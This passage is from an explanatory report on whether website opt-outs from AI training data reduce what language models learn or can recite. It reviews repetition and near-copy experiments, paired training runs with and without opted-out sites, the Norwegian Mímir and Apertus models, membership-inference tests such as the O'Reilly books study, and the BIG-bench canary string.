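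Several retellings can teach a fact better than the same number of exact copies, which matters for opt-outs because the retellings are often on other publishers' sites. Wei and colleagues found the same in their 8-billion-parameter model, which was better at recovering details from a name alone after training on many paraphrased biographies than on many identical ones. But paraphrasing didn't always help. A model trained on paraphrased test questions couldn't answer the original versions.

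### How many mentions are enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each invented person's details came to about 48 bits. Models with up to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when the training text stated each fact 1,000 times. Stating each fact 100 times instead, a 90% reduction, halved this to about 1 bit per parameter.

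That result comes from training text that contained only biographies. When seven-eighths of the text was filler, the models stored about one-fifteenth as much at 100 exposures as at 1,000. The web contains a lot of filler, so a large cut in exposures may reduce what models learn from web text by more than the biography-only experiment suggests.

More recent experiments insert invented facts into natural text. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) did this to study training with low-precision numbers, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) to study learning across languages. The table compares their results with those of the controlled experiments above.

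| Experiment | What the model had to do | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Recite Wikipedia passages exactly | First measurable effect at 16 |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Supply a missing detail when given the rest of a biography | Close to 100% accuracy at 16 |
| *What the Loss Curve Misses* | Recall facts from inserted biographies | Rarely at 8 or fewer; improvement between about 10 and 100 |
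| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, 360 million parameters | Answer multiple-choice questions about invented facts | Fast improvement up to 300; levels off near 1,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, up to 500 million parameters | Store as many facts as possible | 1,000 |

These numbers differ because the tasks, models and corpora differ, so there is no universal threshold. The number of copies needed also varies between facts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts mentioned ten times or fewer and forgot some mentioned more than a thousand times. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained different models on the same data and found that they did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

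How many repetitions a model needs may also depend on what it already knows about the subject. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave existing models further training on new information. The models learned facts about frequently mentioned places, but soon forgot many of those facts, and they learned almost nothing about rarely mentioned places. A model might therefore learn a newspaper's scoop about a famous politician from fewer mentions than one about an unknown contractor.

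### Learning from near-copies

Edited copies also help a model memorise a passage. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much each edited copy adds. The researchers further trained four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on artificial 100-token passages, each included once in its original form and several times in edited form. They then tested how clearly each model's predictions revealed that it had seen the original, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

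| Alteration | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase written by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

By this measure, five lightly edited reposts of an article are worth about three exact copies. But the experiment always included one exact copy, so it doesn't show what happens when an opt-out removes the original and leaves only the reposts.

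Paraphrases did little to help a model recite an article, and most of the help they gave seemed to come from words they shared with the original. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, which measured whether a model learned facts, because paraphrases can help a great deal with that.

Near-copies are common in some kinds of text. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed by 14 edits or fewer. Shilov and colleagues chose heavily repeated passages, so an ordinary news article would have far fewer.

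### Completing passages after their removal

A model can sometimes complete a passage even if the exact text never appeared in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, demonstrated this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

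2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly.

3. They deleted those 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the corpus.

4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

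The 40% is a share of passages that the first model had memorised, so it would be much lower for ordinary text. The researchers searched the corpus for a random selection of the passages that the new models could still reproduce, and found near-copies of every one. Under the strictest deletion, the passages that models could still reproduce were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. No model reproduced a deleted passage without a near-copy or a pattern to follow.

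*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model. Many of the passages the model memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which few publishers would opt out to protect. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-copy should count as training data, which would mean these models had been trained on the passages after all.

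Because an opt-out leaves exact copies on other sites, it should prevent fewer completions than either deletion did.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried to teach models a text without showing it to them intact. They created up to 2,000 altered versions of a text, such as an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and trained existing models further on them. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned one of the texts when half the tokens in each version had been replaced with random ones. But when each version contained only separate 25-token pieces of the text, the models mostly failed to put the pieces together. Short quotations scattered over the web are more like those pieces, so a model is unlikely to learn a whole article from them.

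### Inferring facts from scattered hints

Models can also work out a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave models further training on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In other tasks, they used individual coin tosses to work out whether the coin was biased, and described a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

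The study was motivated by the removal of dangerous knowledge, but the same mechanism could undermine a publisher's opt-out. If a council publishes its total spending on bridge repairs and the price of all but one, a model could in principle learn the missing price by subtraction, without seeing the newspaper article that reported it.

Models probably learn little from journalism this way. The researchers filled the training sets with consistent hints that determined the answer, and even then models inferred it unreliably, especially smaller ones. Many facts in an investigation, such as what a witness saw, leave no similar set of numbers from which a model could infer them.

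### Which facts an opt-out should affect

Removing a source from the training data should have the most effect when the model would otherwise see a fact often enough to learn it, and most of those exposures would come from that source.

Suppose the repaired bridge from the earlier example collapses, and news outlets around the world report it. The regional newspaper had investigated the repair and mentions the contractor's price in dozens of follow-up stories. One of its articles also names a junior inspector. The counts in the table are invented, and the last column applies the results of the experiments above.

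| Fact | Mentions in the corpus | Mentions after the newspaper opts out | Expected effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge collapsed | 5,000 | 4,900 | Too small to detect |
| The contractor's price | 40 | 5 | Large |
| The inspector's name | 1 | 0 | Small, because the model would probably not have learned it |

By the rule of thumb from BLOOM, the newspaper's opt-out would lower accuracy on questions about the collapse by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even if half of the pages about the collapse disappeared, accuracy would fall by only about 3 points. The opt-out matters more for the price, because it reduces the number of copies from a range in which models often learn a fact to one in which they rarely do.

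In general, opt-outs should matter most for rare text and for facts held by one source, and least for widely repeated facts. But some facts, like the inspector's name, can be so rare that the model would not have learned them even without the opt-out.

The prediction for word-for-word recitation is less encouraging for publishers. An article that exists only on the newspaper's site usually has too few copies for a model to recite, so an opt-out has little to prevent. A model is much more likely to recite an article with hundreds of copies, but the publisher's opt-out removes few of them. The main exception is text that a publisher repeats across many of its own pages and nobody else copies.

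### Whether larger models weaken opt-outs

Larger models generally learn from fewer exposures. Carlini et al. and Wei et al. both found this for memorised text, and *FictionalQA* (2025) calls it a consistent result in the literature. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) extends the finding to skills by inserting two artificial tasks into pretraining at controlled frequencies, using models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not.

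It would be easy to conclude that opt-outs will become less effective as models grow, but that is only true for some facts. Suppose a small model needs 50 exposures to learn a fact and a large model needs 5:

| Exposures before and after the opt-out | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 80, then 20 | The opt-out prevents learning | The model learns the fact anyway |
| 10, then 2 | The model would not have learned the fact | The opt-out prevents learning |

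Partial removal is less effective with a larger model for facts that many other pages repeat. But an opt-out can be more effective for rarer facts, because a larger model could learn them from the opted-out content when a smaller model would not.

Larger models may also learn more from the copies that remain. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If so, a translation of an article could become a better substitute for the original. Shilov and colleagues found that shared words mattered much more than shared meaning, but they note that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

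Models may remain poor at recalling very rare facts for some time. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That estimate does not account for later improvements in training, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge even though models have grown larger.

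Commercial developers also train on larger corpora, which weakens the effect of each copy. Wei and colleagues' largest corpus had 500 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Nobody has run a controlled experiment at that scale, so it is uncertain how many exposures today's largest models need.

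## Paired training runs: what changes when opted-out sites are removed

In the most direct experiment so far, removing opted-out sites from the training data barely changed small models' general capability. It is harder to tell how much the removal reduced their knowledge of those sites' content, because even the model trained on the full data had learned very little of it.

### The data compliance gap

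Fan and colleagues, who audited FineWeb-Edu for surviving copies, also trained models on the unfiltered and compliant versions of that corpus. They define the data compliance gap as the test score of the model trained on the unfiltered version minus that of the model trained on the compliant one. A positive gap means including the opted-out sites improved the score. The size of the gap depends on the test, the model and the length of training.

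The researchers measured it in two ways:

1. From scratch: they trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the unfiltered corpus and another on 100 billion tokens of the compliant corpus. Both had 1.5 billion parameters.

2. By late addition: they took a model that had seen only compliant text and finished its training several times over, with or without some opted-out pages in the mix. In this last phase, called the cooldown, the software makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters.

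The first design measures the gap exactly. The second needs less compute because one long run serves several comparisons, but it only approximates the gap. Wei and colleagues found that models retain text from the end of training better than text from the beginning, so adding a source late could exaggerate its contribution.

In the from-scratch runs, Fan and colleagues trained both models on the same amount of text, so a shortage of text can't explain any gap between them. But they trained only one model per condition, so their results don't show how much two runs on the same corpus would differ by chance.

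### General capability

The researchers gave the models ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They trained a third model on the compliant corpus minus 1,158 news publishers, to simulate a future in which the whole news industry opts out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens. The table gives the average score and the scores on three of the tests: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and WinoGrande (working out which of two nouns a sentence refers to).

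| Training text | Average of ten tests | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Compliant | 42.8 | 69.1 | 42.0 | 57.5 |
| Compliant, news publishers also removed | 42.6 | 69.1 | 42.0 | 55.2 |

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads 41.4 to 41.1. Removing websites is unlikely to make a model better at working out which noun a sentence refers to, so the 5-point gain on WinoGrande is probably chance. This suggests that a single test score can vary by about that much at random.

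Some of the ten tests couldn't have revealed a gap. CommonsenseQA, for example, offers five answers per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and the three models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. On tests where the models did much better than guessing, such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the unfiltered and compliant models scored within one percentage point of each other. This is decent evidence that the opted-out sites contributed little to general capability at this scale.

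Removing the news publishers also didn't lower scores on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think republished articles and other sources made up for the loss. Another possible explanation is that a model this small learned little from the news in the first place.

### Tables, false claims and medicine

The unfiltered model did noticeably better on two of the six kinds of question in Pinocchio, a collection of factual tests. One kind covers facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other covers claims that people have altered to mislead language models. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

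Neither explanation has been tested separately. The questions about tables come from Wikipedia, so if the gap is real, the compliant model probably lacked training on structured text more than it lacked the particular facts. With six categories and one run per condition, a gap or two could also appear by chance.

The late-addition experiment looked at subjects separately. Fan and colleagues took opted-out news, medical, and mathematics and science sites from the 50 that had lost the most documents, and returned one group at a time. They did this near the end of a short run (100 billion tokens in all) and of a long one (1.7 trillion). Only the medical sites had a consistent effect, and only in the long run:

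| Text in the cooldown | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, short run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| With medical sites | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| With news sites | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| With mathematics and science sites | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

PubMedQA is a set of questions about biomedical research. All eight of its scores are multiples of 0.2, so the test probably has 500 questions, and the gain from 61.4 to 63.0 would be eight more correct answers. That is weak evidence alone, but it looks stronger because the second medical test moved the same way and because adding irrelevant sites changed the PubMedQA score by no more than 0.2 points in the long training run. Repeating the run would still give better evidence than either of these results.

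The medical sites may stand out because there was more of them. Fan and colleagues returned each group in its natural proportion, and the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. In a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, that works out as follows:

| Sites returned | Opted-out tokens in the short cooldown (10 billion tokens) | Opted-out tokens in the long cooldown (100 billion tokens) |
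|---|---|---|
| Medical | About 22 million | About 220 million |
| Mathematics and science | About 3 million | About 31 million |
| News | About 2 million | About 22 million |

The long-run medical model therefore received at least seven times as much opted-out text as any other. This larger amount could explain why the medical gain appeared only in the long run. The news result shows only that a tiny amount of news made no visible difference, so news could still be useful in larger amounts.

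The researchers describe the overall compliance gap on Pinocchio as less prominent after longer training. But the gain on health and science claims grew from 0.6 points in the short run to 2.4 in the long one. There are too few runs to say whether more training generally shrinks the gap.

### The New York Times test

General tests can't show whether an opt-out protects a particular publisher, so Fan and colleagues tested the models on 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the unfiltered corpus. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article and measured the longest unbroken stretch of text that its continuation shared with the original.

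The evaluation also used two sets of 1,000 four-option questions. In one set, the model must pick the real continuation of a passage over three edited versions that contain factual errors. The other set covers facts in the articles.

| Training | Longest shared stretch | Real continuation picked | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 100 billion tokens | 23.11 | 50.6% | 28.9% |
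| Compliant, 100 billion | 21.27 | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Compliant without news publishers, 100 billion | 21.06 | 48.9% | 27.3% |
| Compliant for 90 billion, then unfiltered for 10 billion | 21.74 | 50.4% | 26.9% |
| Compliant, with opted-out news in the last 10 billion | 21.33 | 48.4% | 28.0% |
| Compliant, 1.7 trillion | 21.65 | 50.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers conclude that complying with opt-outs reduces verbatim memorisation but also means the model learns somewhat less from the articles. Both differences between the first two rows are consistent with this conclusion, but neither is large enough to be strong evidence.

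A score on 1,000 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The usual measure of this is the standard error, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

```
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)
               = √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 1,000)
               ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points
```

The factual loss is also 1.4 points (28.9 minus 27.5). Because both scores are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is larger, at about 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 2.5, so the data are compatible with a real loss, no loss, or a slight benefit from compliance. The test would need about 8,000 questions for a difference of 1.4 points to reach two standard errors.

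This calculation treats the two scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a tighter interval, but that requires the individual answers.

The other rows also suggest that the differences may be noise. The model that finished training on unfiltered text had the lowest factual score, below the model trained without pages from the listed news publishers. If the scores tracked exposure to the newspaper, the model that finished on unfiltered text should have scored higher than that one.

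### Little to lose

Guessing gives a score of 25% on the factual questions. If a model has learned some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 28.9% means it has learned about 5% of them, and 27.5% means about 3%. The unfiltered model had learned almost nothing that the test could detect, so removing opted-out sites from the training data could lower its score only slightly.

One reason is that these models were trained on only a small part of the corpus. The unfiltered version has 4.9 trillion tokens, and a 100-billion-token run covers about 2% of them. If the software sampled the text evenly, any one copy of an article had about a 1 in 50 chance of being in the run. Most of the 12,800 articles may therefore never have been used to train the unfiltered model, although those with several copies had better odds. The repetition experiments also suggest that training on an article once would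 rarely have been enough.

Much larger models did far better on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the questions, answered 99.0% correctly when given the article and 91.7% without it, and GPT-4o answered 89.8%. The models may have learned the facts in training, from the newspaper or another source. They may also have worked out many answers from the wording, since a question written by a language model can reveal which option is most plausible.

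A better test would use only facts that appear nowhere outside the opted-out articles. The model would also need to be large enough, and trained long enough, to learn a good share of those facts when the articles are included. Unless the unfiltered model scores well above the baseline, a small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is weak evidence about the opt-out's effect.

### Overlap without exposure

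The compliant model shared a stretch of text with each article that averaged 21.27 in length, almost certainly measured in characters. Fan and colleagues don't give the unit, but more than twenty shared words per article would mean heavy copying, which their other measure of overlap rules out. The phrase "the United States and" is 21 characters long. Any model that writes fluent news prose will produce phrases like that, and it can also repeat names from the prompt that reappear later in the article.

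Reposted copies and near-copies can add to the overlap. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues faced the same problem in their deletion experiment. To find out which passages were simply predictable, they checked whether models trained on other text could complete them too.

A score above zero therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on the article. The relevant measure is how far the score exceeds that of a similar model that certainly wasn't. In the test with edited passages, the model trained without news publishers picked the real continuation 48.9% of the time, nearly twice the rate for guessing, probably because the real version tends to read more naturally than one with an error in it. That figure alone could wrongly suggest that the model had been trained on the newspaper.

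The unfiltered model's advantage in copying is about two characters. With prompts of 128 and 512 tokens, its advantage was 1.2 and 1.7 characters, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt length. But all three comparisons involve the same two models, so a chance difference in training that made one of them slightly better at newspaper phrasing would affect all three.

The unfiltered model's advantage is unlikely to come from reciting the articles. If the model had seen only 1 in 50 of them and its whole advantage came from those, it would have had to reproduce about 90 extra characters of each, which is a lot after seeing an article once or twice in training. And when the researchers added the opted-out news sites back to the training data at the end of the long run, the average overlap fell slightly, from 21.65 to 21.50.

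The *Times* test is consistent with models memorising less when developers honour opt-outs, but it doesn't establish that they do. The repetition experiments provide a stronger argument that opt-outs prevent recitation, but it applies only if no other copies remain in the training data.

### Removing the same amount of text by subject

Which text an exclusion removes matters much more than how much it removes. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, using 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, removing different sentences for each run. They then asked each resulting model, in Persian, to choose the right answer over four similar wrong ones.

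| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that mention neither the subjects nor the answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that mention a subject together with its answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention a subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No training on Persian at all | – | 26.0% |

Opt-outs removed about 8% of FineWeb-Edu, close to the share removed in the second and fourth rows. Removing that much at random had no effect here, but removing it by subject lowered the score by 14.2 points, about 70% of what the model had gained from the Persian text.

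The last row is the baseline without exposure. Random guessing would score 20%, but a model with no Persian training scored 26.0%. Comparing the 32.4% score with guessing instead of this baseline would make the remaining knowledge look about twice as large. Oji and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.4 points to facts the model had learned in English, which suggests that coverage in another language can partly replace removed text, though not very well. Persian and English use different scripts, so two related languages might share more.

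Removing only the sentences that stated a fact outright left much of the knowledge in place. The researchers suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. A publisher's opt-out is more thorough because it removes whole pages, but only from the publisher's own site.

The effect of a real opt-out should fall between those of the random removal and the removal by subject, depending on how many other sites report the same facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the random removal kept every sentence about the 500 facts by design, while an opt-out removes everything on the site.

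### Norwegian books and newspapers

Publishers' text made a clear difference in Norway's Mímir project. The Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The National Library of Norway had digitised most of the country's books and newspapers, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes 7-billion-parameter models trained on this collection with the rightholders' consent.

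The base corpus had 40 billion words and left out books and newspapers under publishers' control. The extended corpus included them and had 82 billion words. The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% better on average across 28 Norwegian language tasks.

The researchers also gave the base model further training on particular kinds of publishers' text:

| Text added to the base model | Average change |
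|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

These are relative changes in score, so they aren't directly comparable with the points in Fan and colleagues' results. The contrast is still striking, since news contributed next to nothing there. Norwegian has far less text online than English, so fewer other pages can replace a newspaper's content. The Norwegian project also added billions of words of journalism, including paywalled articles, whereas the opted-out news sites were a tiny part of FineWeb-Edu.

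Some of the Norwegian gain has other causes. Both main models trained for the same number of steps, but the base model went through its smaller corpus about three times and the extended model went through its larger one about twice, so the extended model saw more varied text. Only about 26 billion of the extra 42 billion words came from the publishers. Most of the rest was text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the mix of languages constant. The models in the second table also had about 16% more training than the base model they were compared with. The fiction result shows that extra training alone wasn't enough for a gain, but the exact percentages are unreliable because no control model was trained further on ordinary text.

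The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the additional text may help less once a model has trained on a great deal of text, or that Mistral may have already trained on similar material. Nobody outside the company can check the second explanation, because Mistral's training data are not public.

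A removal made after the study comes closer to a real opt-out. Some rightholders saw the results and objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The researchers then removed about 1 billion of the base corpus's 40 billion words and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. Removing a few publishers therefore had little effect on general capability, even in a small language, whereas leaving out nearly all publishers' books and newspapers seems to have reduced it considerably.

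### Apertus, a compliant model without a twin

Apertus shows that developers can respect opt-outs and still build a useful large model. Its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions were trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Fan and colleagues used for the models they trained from scratch. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared both versions with other models before any of them had been trained as chatbots. The table shows average scores on six tests of language understanding and seven of factual knowledge, many of them multilingual.

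| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive. The larger 70B model matches Llama on language but scores almost 8 points lower on facts, barely above the smaller Apertus. This is roughly what one would expect if opt-outs mattered more for large models, which can learn rarer facts. But a training problem could also explain it, and the developers suspect that they made the 70B model's adjustments during training too small.

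The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in much more than their treatment of opt-outs. The Apertus developers also filtered out toxic text and some personal data, used only openly available sources, and devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English. If Apertus failed to recite a newspaper article, that wouldn't show that the opt-out was responsible, because the developers' training method suppresses word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times during training.

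Isolating the effect of removing opted-out pages would require a second model, trained in the same way on the same sources but with those pages left in. Nobody has trained one. A cheaper option would be to continue training Apertus with and without those pages, as in Fan and colleagues' second design.

Later assessments have the same limitation. The Apertus website describes the models as competitive with the best open models of the same size. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks that make the model less competitive. Those weaknesses would be evidence against opt-outs only if an otherwise identical model trained without the opt-out filter did not have them.

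### Two readings of a near-zero gap

Developers can take a gap near zero as good news because it means that respecting opt-outs does little harm to a model's performance. Publishers may be disappointed, since the same result seems to mean that the opt-out withheld little from the model. The developers' interpretation has better support. Fan and colleagues measured what most developers care about, and even removing more than a thousand news publishers didn't lower the average score on general tests. That interpretation remains uncertain for large models and for specialised fields such as medicine.

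The publisher's reading doesn't follow from the general tests at all, since a model can lose everything it knew about one newspaper without getting worse at school science. On tests of a publisher's own material, the meaning of a small gap depends on how well the unfiltered model did:

| Unfiltered model | Compliant model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the baseline | About the same | Other pages taught the same thing |
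| Near the baseline | Near the baseline | Neither model learned it |
| Well above the baseline | Near the baseline | The opt-out withheld it |

The easy science questions belong in the first row, and the factual questions about the *New York Times* belong in the second. A publisher therefore can't use the *Times* results to judge whether an opt-out would protect the same articles from a model that can learn them. No paired run has yet produced a clear case of the third row for a real publisher. Oji and colleagues came close, but only by removing every mention of a subject from the Persian text, which no website owner can do.

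## Tests of deployed models: can outsiders tell what was learned?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a commercial model learned a text in training, even if the training data are secret. But they can seldom show where the text came from, so their tests rarely settle whether an opt-out worked.

### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that training on a text makes a model better at predicting that text. A tester works in three steps:

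1. Collect suspect texts, which the model may have trained on, and comparison texts, which it can't have trained on.

2. Give each text a score for how familiar the model finds it.

3. Check whether the suspect texts score higher than the comparison texts.

The simplest score uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text:

```
loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)
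```

A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but simple or formulaic text also has a low loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a common correction, which subtracts the loss of a smaller reference model that has memorised little. If both models predict a text well, the text is probably just easy to predict. Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as unusual names and numbers.

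Companies that sell only a model's answers don't reveal these probabilities. Testers can instead ask the model to pick out the original passage from among several paraphrases.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen suspect text scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

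### Old texts and new texts

The comparison texts are the weak point of these tests. Testers usually choose texts published after the model's training data end, to be sure that it never trained on them. The suspect texts are then older, and the model may predict them better only because its training data included other texts with the names, events and phrases of their time.

*SoK* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a program that checks only which words a text contains. Without using the model under test, the program separated suspect texts from comparison texts significantly better than chance. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) makes the same point and adds that two groups of texts can match on average but still be distinguishable by their unusual texts.

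*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) checked this by running membership tests on two sets of Wikipedia articles that Pythia, a family of open models, had not trained on. One set was older, and the other was written after 2023. The tests still separated the sets, so they were detecting the articles' age.

This flaw affects the test a publisher would most naturally run. A newspaper that opted out in August 2023 could compare its earlier articles with its later ones, and might well find that a model knows the earlier ones better. The opt-out could explain the difference, but so could the articles' dates. Other sites have also had more time to copy the earlier articles.

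When training texts and unseen texts have similar dates, the tests often barely distinguish them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons: training on a text once, as part of a huge corpus, leaves little trace of it in the model, and unseen texts share many phrases with training texts.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried two published methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. They used 1,000 old books, 500 of which were in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The methods barely distinguished those 500 from the rest, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 (0.5 is chance), although the same methods had reached 0.86 and 0.88 on other models.

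### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used the quiz method to check whether OpenAI had trained models on paywalled text. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are all old models now.

The material came from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming manuals. O'Reilly gives away chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of the other chapters, and charges for the rest. The researchers divided the books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They asked the OpenAI models to pick the original from the four versions, repeating the question with the options in all 24 possible orders. They averaged the results for each book and compared books published before a model's training cutoff with those published after it.

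| Model | Correct picks in books from after the cutoff | AUC for paywalled text (95% interval) | AUC for free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Guessing would give 25% in the first column of figures. GPT-4o scored three times that on books supposedly too recent for it to have seen, because a capable model can often recognise a paraphrase by its style. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of training, as in the *New York Times* test. The AUC is more informative because it compares scores on older and newer books. For paywalled text, GPT-4o scored higher on the older book in about four out of five possible pairs.

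The comparison depends on only five newer books, and two of them were partly available before the cutoff because O'Reilly had released draft chapters online. This probably made GPT-4o's result look weaker than it should, since leaving out one of the two raises its AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. But it also leaves only three books that were clearly unseen.

Dates are less of a problem here than in most membership tests, because a passage and its paraphrases contain the same names and events. Rosenblat and colleagues also tried false cutoff dates, and those earlier than the real one gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for individual passages, compared with 0.64 for the real date. When they shuffled the labels "before" and "after" at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles matched GPT-4o's score on paywalled text. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed no clear recognition, which is also evidence against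 an effect of dates, although a smaller model may memorize less.

The finding that paywalled text scored higher than free text is much less reliable. When the researchers compared passages just before and just after the end of each free preview, the free passages had a slightly higher AUC (0.80 against 0.74), a difference well within what chance could produce.

One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. Even so, the study's controls make its results reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text from some of the books.

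The study doesn't show how OpenAI got the text. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, and the researchers also mention quotations on other websites and excerpts that users may have typed into ChatGPT as possible sources. A robots.txt ban on O'Reilly's own site would not have blocked any of these routes. A paywall isn't a machine-readable opt-out, and the researchers didn't examine the publisher's opt-out signals.

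The same quiz may not work on current models. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that it could stop distinguishing seen from unseen passages once a model picks the original more than 96% of the time in unseen books. GPT-4o already picked the original 78% of the time in such books.

### The BIG-bench canary string

A planted marker makes it easier to rule out coincidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long random string it has never seen. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models released in 2022. Its files contain a canary string, which is a unique sequence of hexadecimal characters, and a request that developers exclude any document containing it from their training data, since models could otherwise learn the answers in advance.

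Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers, so a developer that filters for it removes those files too. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives points for such markers and for providing a way to check whether a model trained on the test.

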